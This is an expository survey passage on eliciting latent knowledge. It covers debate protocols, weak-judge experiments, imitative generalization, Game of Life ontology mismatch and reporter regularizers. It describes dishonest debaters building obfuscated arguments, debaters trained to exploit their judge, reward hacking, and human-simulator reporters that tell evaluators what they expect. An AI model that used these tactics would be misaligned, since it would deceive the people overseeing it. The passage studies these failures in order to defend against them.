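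Experiments with people had already exposed a different weakness in debate. Barnes recruited people who knew some physics to debate physics problems before judges who knew very little. The debaters tried to win by any means, and the researchers changed the rules whenever dishonesty helped them win.

Many of the tricks that dishonest debaters used had a remedy. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the developers can save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no record of the debate after that point. *Debate update* describes this and several other fixes, along with one problem that Barnes and Christiano couldn't solve, which they call obfuscated arguments.

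In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. For example, a standard test can quickly show that the product of two huge primes has factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way, and almost every piece the judge examines will be true.

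Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried because their debaters could build similar arguments for every physics question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, claims that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims are probably false, and the debater can easily defend the answer by assuming them.

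Honest arguments can look much the same. In one honest physics argument, the debaters already had about 30 points to consider after expanding less than half the tree. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single point. If a thousand-step argument has one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it, so when the check finds nothing, the judge still can't tell whether the argument is sound.

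The original theory of debate avoided this difficulty by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without this assumption, judges can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They think many important decisions depend on arguments of neither kind. An expert can often be 90% confident of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

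This limit matters for latent knowledge, since a predictor may rely on a pattern because it held throughout the training data, without any chain of reasoning behind it. Barnes told Filan that debate is at best extremely inefficient at extracting such knowledge, because checking the pattern would mean going back through the data every time the pattern came up. If gradient descent taught the predictor about the transistors in this way, a debater might know that the camera will fail but still be unable to persuade the judge.

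### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to obfuscated arguments by giving the two debaters different jobs. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator assigns each part of the defence a probability of being true, instead of having to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability p that the true answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw with probability p agrees with its answer.
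2. The prover breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it, and says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws a random set of answers from them and works out what these imply for the original question, writing v = 1 for yes and v = 0 for no.
4. The prover receives an amount proportional to s × (v − p), where s is 1 if it said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses the same amount.
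5. The prover picks one subclaim to break up next, and its probability becomes the new p. In the last round, human judgement supplies v.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, human judgement will confirm the subclaim nine times in ten, and the prover will gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time it will lose 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator can therefore counter the obfuscated argument by giving sensible probabilities, without knowing which subclaim is false.

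But a dishonest estimator could also give a probability of 90% to each of ten true subclaims, and if the conclusion needs all of them, these small doubts would make it look improbable. An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

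If an argument is stable, an estimator that is badly wrong about the conclusion must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 1/ρ as much. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover can make up its earlier losses by tracing the error through successive subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels below the original question. This requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim in the argument. They also prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error η. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions and training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover almost always answers correctly.

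The estimator's effort is "comparable" to the prover's only in a loose sense. The bound on its computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, so ten subclaims add a factor of about a billion. The bound also grows with 1/η², and η must be smaller than the honest prover's reward. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that reward is 1/4,096, which adds another factor of about 17 million. These are upper bounds, and a trained estimator might need far less computation.

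A July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in the first preprint's definition of stability. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* discusses another weak point in the 2025 version, which made arguments stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. The protocol provides no way to confirm that the evidence is independent. The corrected definition covers subclaims that fail together as well as separately, which makes the guarantee stronger but means fewer arguments qualify.

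Commenting on the announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments very much. Her concern had always been how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look like them. The protocol protects the judge by rejecting every unstable argument, including the true ones. She also noted that a model may know things that no argument people can understand would establish, so even a protocol that could tell honest arguments from dishonest ones wouldn't fully solve ELK.

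For the vault's owner, rejecting good plans is a safer mistake than accepting bad ones. An honest prover with no stable argument that the diamond is safe would lose, and the owner would discard the plan. If most good plans are like that, the vault won't be much use. Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the two roles and found that they settled into degenerate strategies, which exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information.

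### Weak judges and strong debaters

Simpler debates have given better results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. Both then made further speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser proposed a solution and argued for it without a critic. The adviser chose its own answer, so it was not forced to defend one it judged to be wrong.

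The tasks were programming problems from CodeContests+, the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and competition mathematics. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, an average of how well they identify correct solutions and how well they identify incorrect ones. In the table, "solution only" means the judge saw no arguments.

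| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Single adviser | Debate | Accuracy gain from adviser to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
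| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Debate beat the single adviser in five of the eight cases. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that an adviser would have persuaded them to accept. On maths, part of the gain arose because the judge did worse with the adviser than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a debate, and for the larger Qwen pair, debate's gain over the solution alone was only about a third of its gain over the adviser.

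Elasky and colleagues describe a capability threshold for judges. A judge above it treats the critic's objection as a claim to check, while a judge below it only summarises what each side said, or tries to check and makes elementary arithmetic mistakes. The critic must also be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or it has nothing to add. The number of problems a judge can solve doesn't determine whether it meets the threshold. In the earlier preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and still gained a lot from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Since the tasks differ and there are only a few pairs, the threshold is a reasonable hypothesis that needs testing on more models.

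Even the judges that benefited may not have checked very much. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The problems were probably harder when the critic was wrong, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's success comes from judges accepting the verdict of a more knowledgeable critic without checking it. Removing every speech after the critic's first verdict made no difference for the stronger pairs. A commenter objected that the setup was a grading aid rather than an adversarial debate, and that macro-F1 could favour it. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with other measures, and the five gains remained.

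Rubber-stamping is a serious weakness when eliciting latent knowledge. These critics had no reason to deceive anyone, and the judge did well to believe them. But a judge that rubber-stamps would also accept the errors of a critic that had learned to say what evaluators expect. Training debaters against a judge adds other risks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which such training improved mathematical reasoning, but debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

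### Human judges

Carro and colleagues ran an experiment with 507 human participants. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

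The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant but modest gain. With a single adviser, who defended the false statement half the time, the share did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Random guessing would have given 50%, so some of the improvement after debate could come from judges with wrong beliefs becoming unsure. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

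Judges' confidence after the debate helped indicate whether they were right. In the pooled debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 27.6% of judgments. An owner could act on the confident judgments and investigate the rest, but a quarter of the confident ones would be wrong, which is far too many when protecting a diamond.

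AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, found the reverse pattern. After debates, AI judges that imitated particular people were 78.5% accurate, and human judges were 70.1% accurate.

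Most comparisons with human judges have tested debate against a weak baseline, a single adviser who had to argue for an assigned side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) let people consult a strong model that could give its own answer. In two studies, none of the more elaborate forms of assistance did better overall than this. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no published test with human judges in which any such protocol had beaten a modern frontier model giving its own answer. Carro and colleagues' study isn't such a test, since their adviser also had an assigned side.

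## Training evaluators on the best available world model

If gradient descent learns about the world more efficiently than people and their assistants can, people could use it to improve their own world model. Imitative generalization searches for the description of the world that lets people who accept it make the best predictions. Evaluators then use that description to answer questions. If the search succeeds, they should understand the camera exploit as well as the predictor does, and so label it correctly.

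Christiano proposed the idea in 2020 and called it learning the prior. Barnes (2021) explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. She regards it as a research proposal rather than an algorithm because too many questions are still open.

### The score that the search maximizes

D is a set of questions with known answers, written as pairs (x, y), and D′ is a set of questions whose answers nobody knows. The usual method is to fit a network to D and apply it to D′. The network's biases then determine which it learns of the rules that fit D equally well.

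Imitative generalization gives that choice to people. Let Z be a description of how the world works, such as a few pages of notes. People can judge how plausible Z is before seeing any data, which gives Prior(Z). They can also judge how probable an answer y is if Z is true, which gives P(y | x, Z). The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

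The sum rewards descriptions from which people would have predicted the known answers, and the prior rewards descriptions they find believable. Nobody has to read all of D, because each judgment concerns a single question. Training goes as follows:

1. People judge the plausibility of many candidate descriptions, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People judge possible answers to questions from D while assuming that a given description is true, and another model learns to predict these judgments.
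3. The search uses both models to look for a description with a high score. As it reaches new kinds of description, people judge some of those too, and the models train on the new judgments.
4. People receive the winning description, Z*, and use it to answer a sample of questions from D′.
5. A final model learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of D′.

People are bad at stating probabilities for whole descriptions, so Barnes proposes asking them which of two descriptions, or two answers, is more likely.

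Each model here only has to imitate people on examples from the same distribution as the ones it will handle later, which networks usually do well. Generalizing from D to D′ depends instead on Z* and on human judgment. But good performance on a sample guarantees good performance only on average. If the final model gave a disastrous answer to one question in a million, a test of a thousand questions would almost certainly miss it.

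### The match with Bayesian updating

The score comes from Bayes' rule. If the answers in D are independent of each other once Z is given, then

P(Z | D) = Prior(Z) × Π P(y | x, Z) / P(D).

Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above, minus log P(D), which is the same for every Z. The Z that maximizes this sum is therefore the description that people would consider most probable if they could study all of D and update their beliefs correctly.

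A single most probable description can hide a lot of doubt, so Z can also be a probability distribution over several hypotheses. The score then averages the log probability of the data D under those hypotheses. In place of the log prior, it subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Z and the prior, which measures how far Z has moved from people's initial beliefs. The Z that maximizes this score is exactly the set of beliefs that a correct Bayesian update on D would produce.

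### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds are called. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some of the huskies in D′ are on grass. A network trained on D could learn that a photograph shows a husky if the lower half has many white pixels, a rule that fits D perfectly but fails for the huskies on grass in D′.

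The figures in this table are invented. D has 1,000 photographs, and people who follow either description assign 90% probability to the correct label for each one. Logarithms are natural.

| | "A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | "Many white pixels in the lower half" |
|---|---|---|
| Human prior | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Log prior | −4.6 | −13.8 |
| Log probability of the 1,000 labels | −105.4 | −105.4 |
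| Total score | −110.0 | −119.2 |
| Label for a husky on grass | Husky | Another breed |

The data fit both descriptions equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. People know that a breed name refers to the animal, not the ground under it. If Z can assign probability to both hypotheses, the best Z gives 99.99% to the wolf-like dog and 0.01% to the white pixels.

The method is useful when there is too much data for people to read, or when the pattern is too complicated for them to work out from a few examples. The dog example doesn't need it, because the labellers could look through D and write their own notes.

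### When the data outweigh the prior

Now suppose that D contains a million photographs and the search includes a third candidate, a table of numbers with instructions for combining them. Anyone can follow the instructions, though nobody can explain why they work. They raise the probability of the correct label from 90% to 90.9%, which adds 0.01 to the log probability of each label on average.

Over a million photographs, that comes to 10,000. The prior favoured the wolf-like dog over the white pixels by only 9.2. For the readable description to still score higher, people would have to think the opaque one less likely by a factor of about 10^4,343.

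They might do so if they treated every arbitrary digit in the table as a coin toss that happened to come out right. A gain of 10,000 offsets about 14,400 coin tosses, or 1.8 kilobytes, so it would outweigh the penalty for a short opaque rule but not for a large network. But with ten trillion data points, the same average gain per data point would offset 18 gigabytes.

This is how a Bayesian update should work, because a description that predicts a million labels better has probably captured something real. But people wanted the prior to keep Z understandable, and enough data will outweigh it.

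Developers could give the prior more weight, but then Z* would predict less well than the predictor, and evaluators would still be missing whatever accounts for the difference. A small average difference can hide large differences in rare cases. An average gain of 0.01 per data point could come from a gain of 1 in one case in a hundred, and in the vault those cases might be the camera exploits.

### Text, annotated networks and libraries

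How much people must give up to make Z readable depends on what kind of object it is. Plain text is the easiest to read, but some knowledge is hard to put into words. Even for identifying dog breeds, diagrams of each breed's features would probably help. A text containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long, even though people already see well. It's much less clear how to write instructions that would let someone predict how a protein folds.

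Barnes also considers a neural network with notes attached to its parts. The notes might describe neuron 327 as responding to dog ears and the last neuron as responding to huskies. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. It can start from a network already trained on D, so it doesn't have to discover everything again.

A blind labeller working from a text would have to go through the photograph pixel by pixel, doing arithmetic to find the edges. With an annotated network, they would only need to know that the parts that detect pointed ears and a fluffy coat had responded, and could treat the low-level vision as a black box.

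But the notes may be false. Calling a snow detector a "husky detector" would fit D just as well. People might catch this by looking at how the parts connect. If the "husky detector" responds whenever there is snow, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they can judge the note implausible and give that Z a low prior. This is an advantage over judging answers alone, but it depends on people understanding the network well enough to judge which structures are plausible.

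Z could also be a library of facts and rules of thumb too large for anyone to read. Two AI debaters would argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, quoting only the relevant passages. Z could then hold far more knowledge, but the method would depend on debate to find the right passages and interpret them fairly.

Each of these options makes the search harder. Gradient descent can adjust a network's weights smoothly but can't adjust sentences that way. People could propose descriptions, and a model could learn to imitate how they explore, but nobody knows whether that would be nearly as efficient as training a network directly. The model that imitates people's forecasts also has to learn how their answers change with Z, which is more work than learning the answers alone. These difficulties could make the method uncompetitive, and Christiano and colleagues consider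 imitative generalization even more speculative than debate or amplification.

Barnes compares imitative generalization with Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and let people use the insights without ever running the network. Imitative generalization would search for the readable object directly instead of extracting it after training. Both approaches require such an object to exist. The team that built OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons respond to, learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart, which is a small piece of evidence that such objects sometimes exist.

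### Putting a probability on a whole world model

The search also needs a value for log Prior(Z) when Z contains a vast number of statements. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving doubts that people can supply this value, even with AI help.

Suppose four sentences say, in slightly different words, that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf, and a fifth says that tomatoes are usually red. Each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky sentences are either all true or all false, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. The tomato sentence is nearly independent of them and lowers the total to about 0.81. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 0.59. If Z repeated the husky sentence in a thousand ways, multiplying would lower its log prior by 105 points, even though the repetitions add no new claim.

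Sorting the statements into independent groups wouldn't solve this. Z would probably be a network that generates statements, and such a network can move from statements about huskies to statements about tomatoes in many small steps. Each statement would be closely related to the ones before and after it, so the groups would have no natural boundary.

In everyday life people manage by thinking about a few statements at a time, and Irving hopes that the probability of the whole Z could similarly follow from the probabilities of small groups of n statements. This can't be true of every Z. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, and take the statements "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match". Each statement has a probability of 1/2, each pair has 1/4, and all three together have 1/4. If the last statement is changed to "the coins differ", the probabilities of the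 single statements and the pairs stay the same, but the three statements can no longer all be true, which nobody could find out by checking pairs.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested debating the probability. One debater says Z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for its first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for its second half given the first. The opponent says the second figure should be 10⁻¹¹. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about one sentence, and a person judges that disagreement.

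Irving objected that a person who sees only one or two statements at the end can settle the matter only if small groups of statements determine the whole. Shah thought the last step was an ordinary debate about one sentence, in which the debaters could quote the rest of Z. Irving replied that neither of them could say what that debate would look like, or whether a person could judge it. He took this as evidence that a suitable procedure may not exist, or may at least take work to find.

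Separate debates can also hide contradictions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds readily to demand, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI system could defend both policies in different debates without contradicting itself in either one. Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes, would let debaters point out how their opponent would have answered another question. That should expose a contradiction between two answers, but not one spread across so much of Z that no short summary can show it to a person.

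Shah worried that more intelligent systems would get better at finding cases where any simplifying assumption fails. Irving answered that some errors stay bounded no matter how clever the opponent is. For example, if a numerical method is stable, nobody can find inputs that make its rounding errors exceed the proven bound. He would like a similar safety margin for Prior(Z), but nobody has worked one out, and he acknowledged that the scheme might fail.

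### A world model without a diamond

Christiano and colleagues put all these difficulties aside and assume that the search works. They still find a counterexample in ontology mismatch.

In the husky example, D and D′ contain the same kind of question, so any description that does well on D must help people name breeds. In the vault example, however, the recordings contain footage, so a description scores well by helping people predict more footage. The owner wants to know about the diamond, but the score doesn't require a description to mention it.

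Christiano and colleagues hoped that the search would add what people's understanding lacks, such as how transistors behave, and leave familiar concepts like robbers and diamonds unchanged. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no concept of a robber or a diamond. Evaluators who adopt it could predict every pixel on the screen without knowing how to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning. This could be worse, because evaluators who didn't notice the change would keep labelling confidently.

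#### The Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life makes the mismatch precise. It is a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. All other cells are dead at the next step.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a post that preceded the 2021 report, treats this grid as the physical world. People can't see single cells. Their camera takes a picture every hundred million steps, which shows how many cells are live in each square of ten million by ten million cells.

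From these counts, people have built a world model with three kinds of thing. "Still life" stays as it is, "soup" changes unpredictably, and "gliders" travel diagonally. People also know some rough rules. For instance, soup may grow, shrink or send out a glider, and still life that touches soup turns into soup.

The predictor forecasts far better because it keeps track of cells. The count of live cells is four for both a two-by-two block, which never changes, and a T shape, which becomes seven cells at the next step.

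Suppose people now get the predictor's model from the search. It consists of the rules for cells and a probability for every starting arrangement. With enough computation, they could use it to forecast the counts better than they could by reasoning about soup. But the rules for cells contain no terms for soup or still life, so people who want to know whether a wall they built out of still life is intact first have to work out which arrangements of a hundred trillion cells count as still life.

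The translation for a glider is known, because a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A direct translator finds the probability of a glider at some place and time by adding up the probabilities of all histories in which the pattern appears there. A human simulator works out what the camera would show and then applies people's rough rules to the counts.

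The two reporters disagree when something manipulates the counts. In the post's example, people are relying on the path of a glider and have surrounded it with a thick wall of still life. An adversary gets through by converting part of the wall into soup that keeps its number of live cells steady. The counts look normal, so the human simulator reports still life, while the direct translator should report soup.

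A correct translation can sound absurd. Some arrangements of cells produce gliders over and over, but people in this world don't know that and mistake them for ordinary soup. If a reporter told them that one of these arrangements was about to produce a billion gliders, they would think this extremely unlikely. Evaluators who reward plausible answers would therefore penalize the correct answer.

#### Messier mismatches

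Christiano and colleagues find examples from fundamental physics useful, but don't expect this sort of mismatch to be common. An AI system might also reason at a higher level than people do. For example, it could forecast events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any single person believes.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about world models that are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours, and that we lack the language to describe. Researchers recognise some of the computation inside large language models, but more of it is unfamiliar. The unfamiliar part might shrink as they learn more about these models, or grow as the models improve. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether finding the correspondence between two world models was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

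### Recognizing the right correspondence

People don't need to be able to discover a model to understand it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that turns it into video. Working out the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But we could run it, watch ourselves on video, and look for whatever in the code corresponds to a person or a chair. Perhaps the right correspondence would be obvious once somebody found it, and the whole job would take only a few years.

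The Game of Life gives some support to the idea that people can recognize correct translations, because anyone who watches five cells move across the grid can see that they form one object. If people could do this reliably, developers could reward a reporter for producing correct translations.

However, it is hard to specify what people would check. One natural test is whether translating the present state into human terms and then applying people's own rules gives the same result as applying the predictor's rules and then translating. But a translation that turns every state into an empty grid always passes this test, because an empty grid stays empty in people's world model.

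Checking the translation against scenarios people already understand would rule out the empty grid. It wouldn't rule out a translation that relies on the camera's counts, because the counts aren't misleading in those scenarios. Training on only easy questions failed to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator for the same reason.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want a procedure that would work for any model the breaker proposes, at least if a team of people or a tree of debates had unlimited time to carry it out. They don't think it's enough that people would probably know the right answer when they saw it. Without such a procedure, evaluators have an excellent predictor but still can't tell which parts of it concern the diamond. The reporter they need to rule out is also harder to catch now, because it simulates people who reason with the best model they can understand.

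Evaluators do benefit from seeing how the predictor computes its variables. If somebody proposes that a certain variable means "the diamond is in the room", and the predictor computes that variable only from the picture on the screen, evaluators can reject the proposal as they would reject a husky detector that responds to snow. This may well solve the problem for an orderly model, in which a small group of variables represents the diamond, but in a messier model with no such group, evaluators would have nothing so simple to inspect.

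### Explanations that stay in language

Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor is part of a research programme called Scientist AI, which aims to keep human concepts in the model from the start. One part of the system proposes theories that would explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The theories are statements in language, so they can mention the diamond. The system also does the forecasting itself, so developers needn't train a model of what people would predict from each theory.

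This keeps the diamond in the system's vocabulary, but the forecasts might still depend mostly on computation that no sentence expresses. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network's explanations may leave out some of its beliefs, and in that case knowledge of the exploit could be among them.

Requiring explanations in language therefore has the same drawback as favouring readable descriptions in imitative generalization. Evaluators lose nothing if theories in language predict as well as an unrestricted network, but if the theories predict worse, they may leave out exactly what the owner needs to know. Scientist AI seems more practical than imitative generalization because it doesn't depend on people evaluating enormous descriptions. Neither method solves the problem of what to do when the best predictions don't come from human concepts.

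### What people have learned from stronger models

Chess offers some evidence on whether people can learn ideas previously found only in a machine. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the system for ideas that human games lack and taught some of them to four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

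AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a vector v with as few non-zero entries as possible for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step.

A vector like this represents something the better continuation has more of, and reversing the inequality finds things it has less of. Schut and colleagues kept the vectors that helped another network learn the relevant positions and carried information more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then collected positions that illustrated each vector and used them as puzzles.

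The grandmasters first tried to solve a set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports the scores.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
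|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per test, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones. The result is encouraging, but we can't tell from four players how much of the improvement came from the teaching.

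Results also varied by idea. One idea combined better placement of a player's own pieces with restrictions on the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another idea valued space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson on this idea but missed it on a new puzzle afterwards.

Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect they fell back on familiar strategies. Evaluators given a better world model might likewise understand its implications and still answer from their old one.

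People can retain strategies they learn from machines and pass them on to others. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment in which successive generations of participants learned a task from those before them. In some populations, the first learners could also watch machine players, whose strategy involved deliberately accepting losses. These populations earned an estimated 405 points more than human-only ones in the first generation after the machines, and 229 more in the fourth. The advantage shrank by nearly half either because people forgot part of the strategy or because the human-only populations caught up.

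*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models teach people the models' concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes. To measure success, researchers would show the person new examples, ask whether the concept applies, and compare the person's answers with the model's. This is a much better test than asking whether people feel they understand. But one of the paper's examples of a concept is that neuron 1383 fires. Someone could learn to predict perfectly when the neuron fires without finding out whether it has anything to do with a diamond.

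The chess study leaves the same question open. AlphaZero and the grandmasters played with the same board, pieces and winning condition, so nobody had to work out which of AlphaZero's activations represented the queen. The grandmasters learned to play more like a stronger system, but the vault's evaluators have to answer a question that the predictor may never represent in their terms.

### Whether the knowledge gap closes

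If evaluators adopted the world model that predicts best, they and the predictor would share one model, which would close the knowledge gap. That would be enough if the model kept the concepts people use to ask their questions. Imitative generalization would then let evaluators label attacks that no feasible amount of human science would have explained to them, which debate and amplification could not do.

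In general, though, labels from better-informed evaluators can't on their own ensure that the reporter is a direct translator. If the evaluators' model has no concept of a diamond, they can predict the footage and still not know whether the diamond is there, and nobody has a procedure for finding the right translation of every such model. A model chosen because people can read it may leave out some of what the predictor knows. Better-informed evaluators would still make training safer against many attacks.

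## Choosing between reporters that answer alike in training

However well informed the evaluators become, training may still produce a human simulator, a reporter that imitates them. Its answers and the direct translator's both match every label the evaluators supply, so developers who want the direct translator have to examine how the reporter computes its answers. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the real goal as a reporter with a particular structure, one that looks up what the predictor has worked out. A reporter that learned to reason for itself on human-level questions won't generalize to harder ones, and the human simulator is only one example of such a reporter.

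A regularizer builds a preference for one structure into training. It is a penalty on some property of the reporter, such as its size or running time, and training minimizes

question-answering loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same loss, and any positive λ favours the one with the lower penalty. If some labels are wrong, λ must also be large enough to outweigh the direct translator's extra loss. But if λ is too large, training will produce a reporter too crude to answer anything.

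In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues examined five penalties that make the human simulator's task harder. For each, they found a case in which training could still select a bad reporter.

### Size and running time

A human simulator has to contain people's whole world model and a way to draw conclusions from it, while a direct translator needs only definitions, such as which of the predictor's variables amount to a diamond. Developers could therefore favor the translator by penalizing complexity, measured for instance as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. They could also train a separate reporter for a single question, since a translator that only answers questions about diamonds needs very few definitions, but a simulator still needs the whole human model to answer them well.

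The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on people's world model, while the translator's size can grow with the predictor's world model. If the predictor models physical fields, the translator may have to convert fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to solid objects before it can count the people in a room.

The sizes in this table are invented. The human simulator takes 10⁹ bits. A general translator takes one bit for every thousand variables in the predictor's Bayes net, and a translator for the diamond question alone takes a hundredth as many bits as the general translator.

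| Variables in the predictor | General translator | Diamond-only translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ bits | 10⁵ bits | 10⁹ bits |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |

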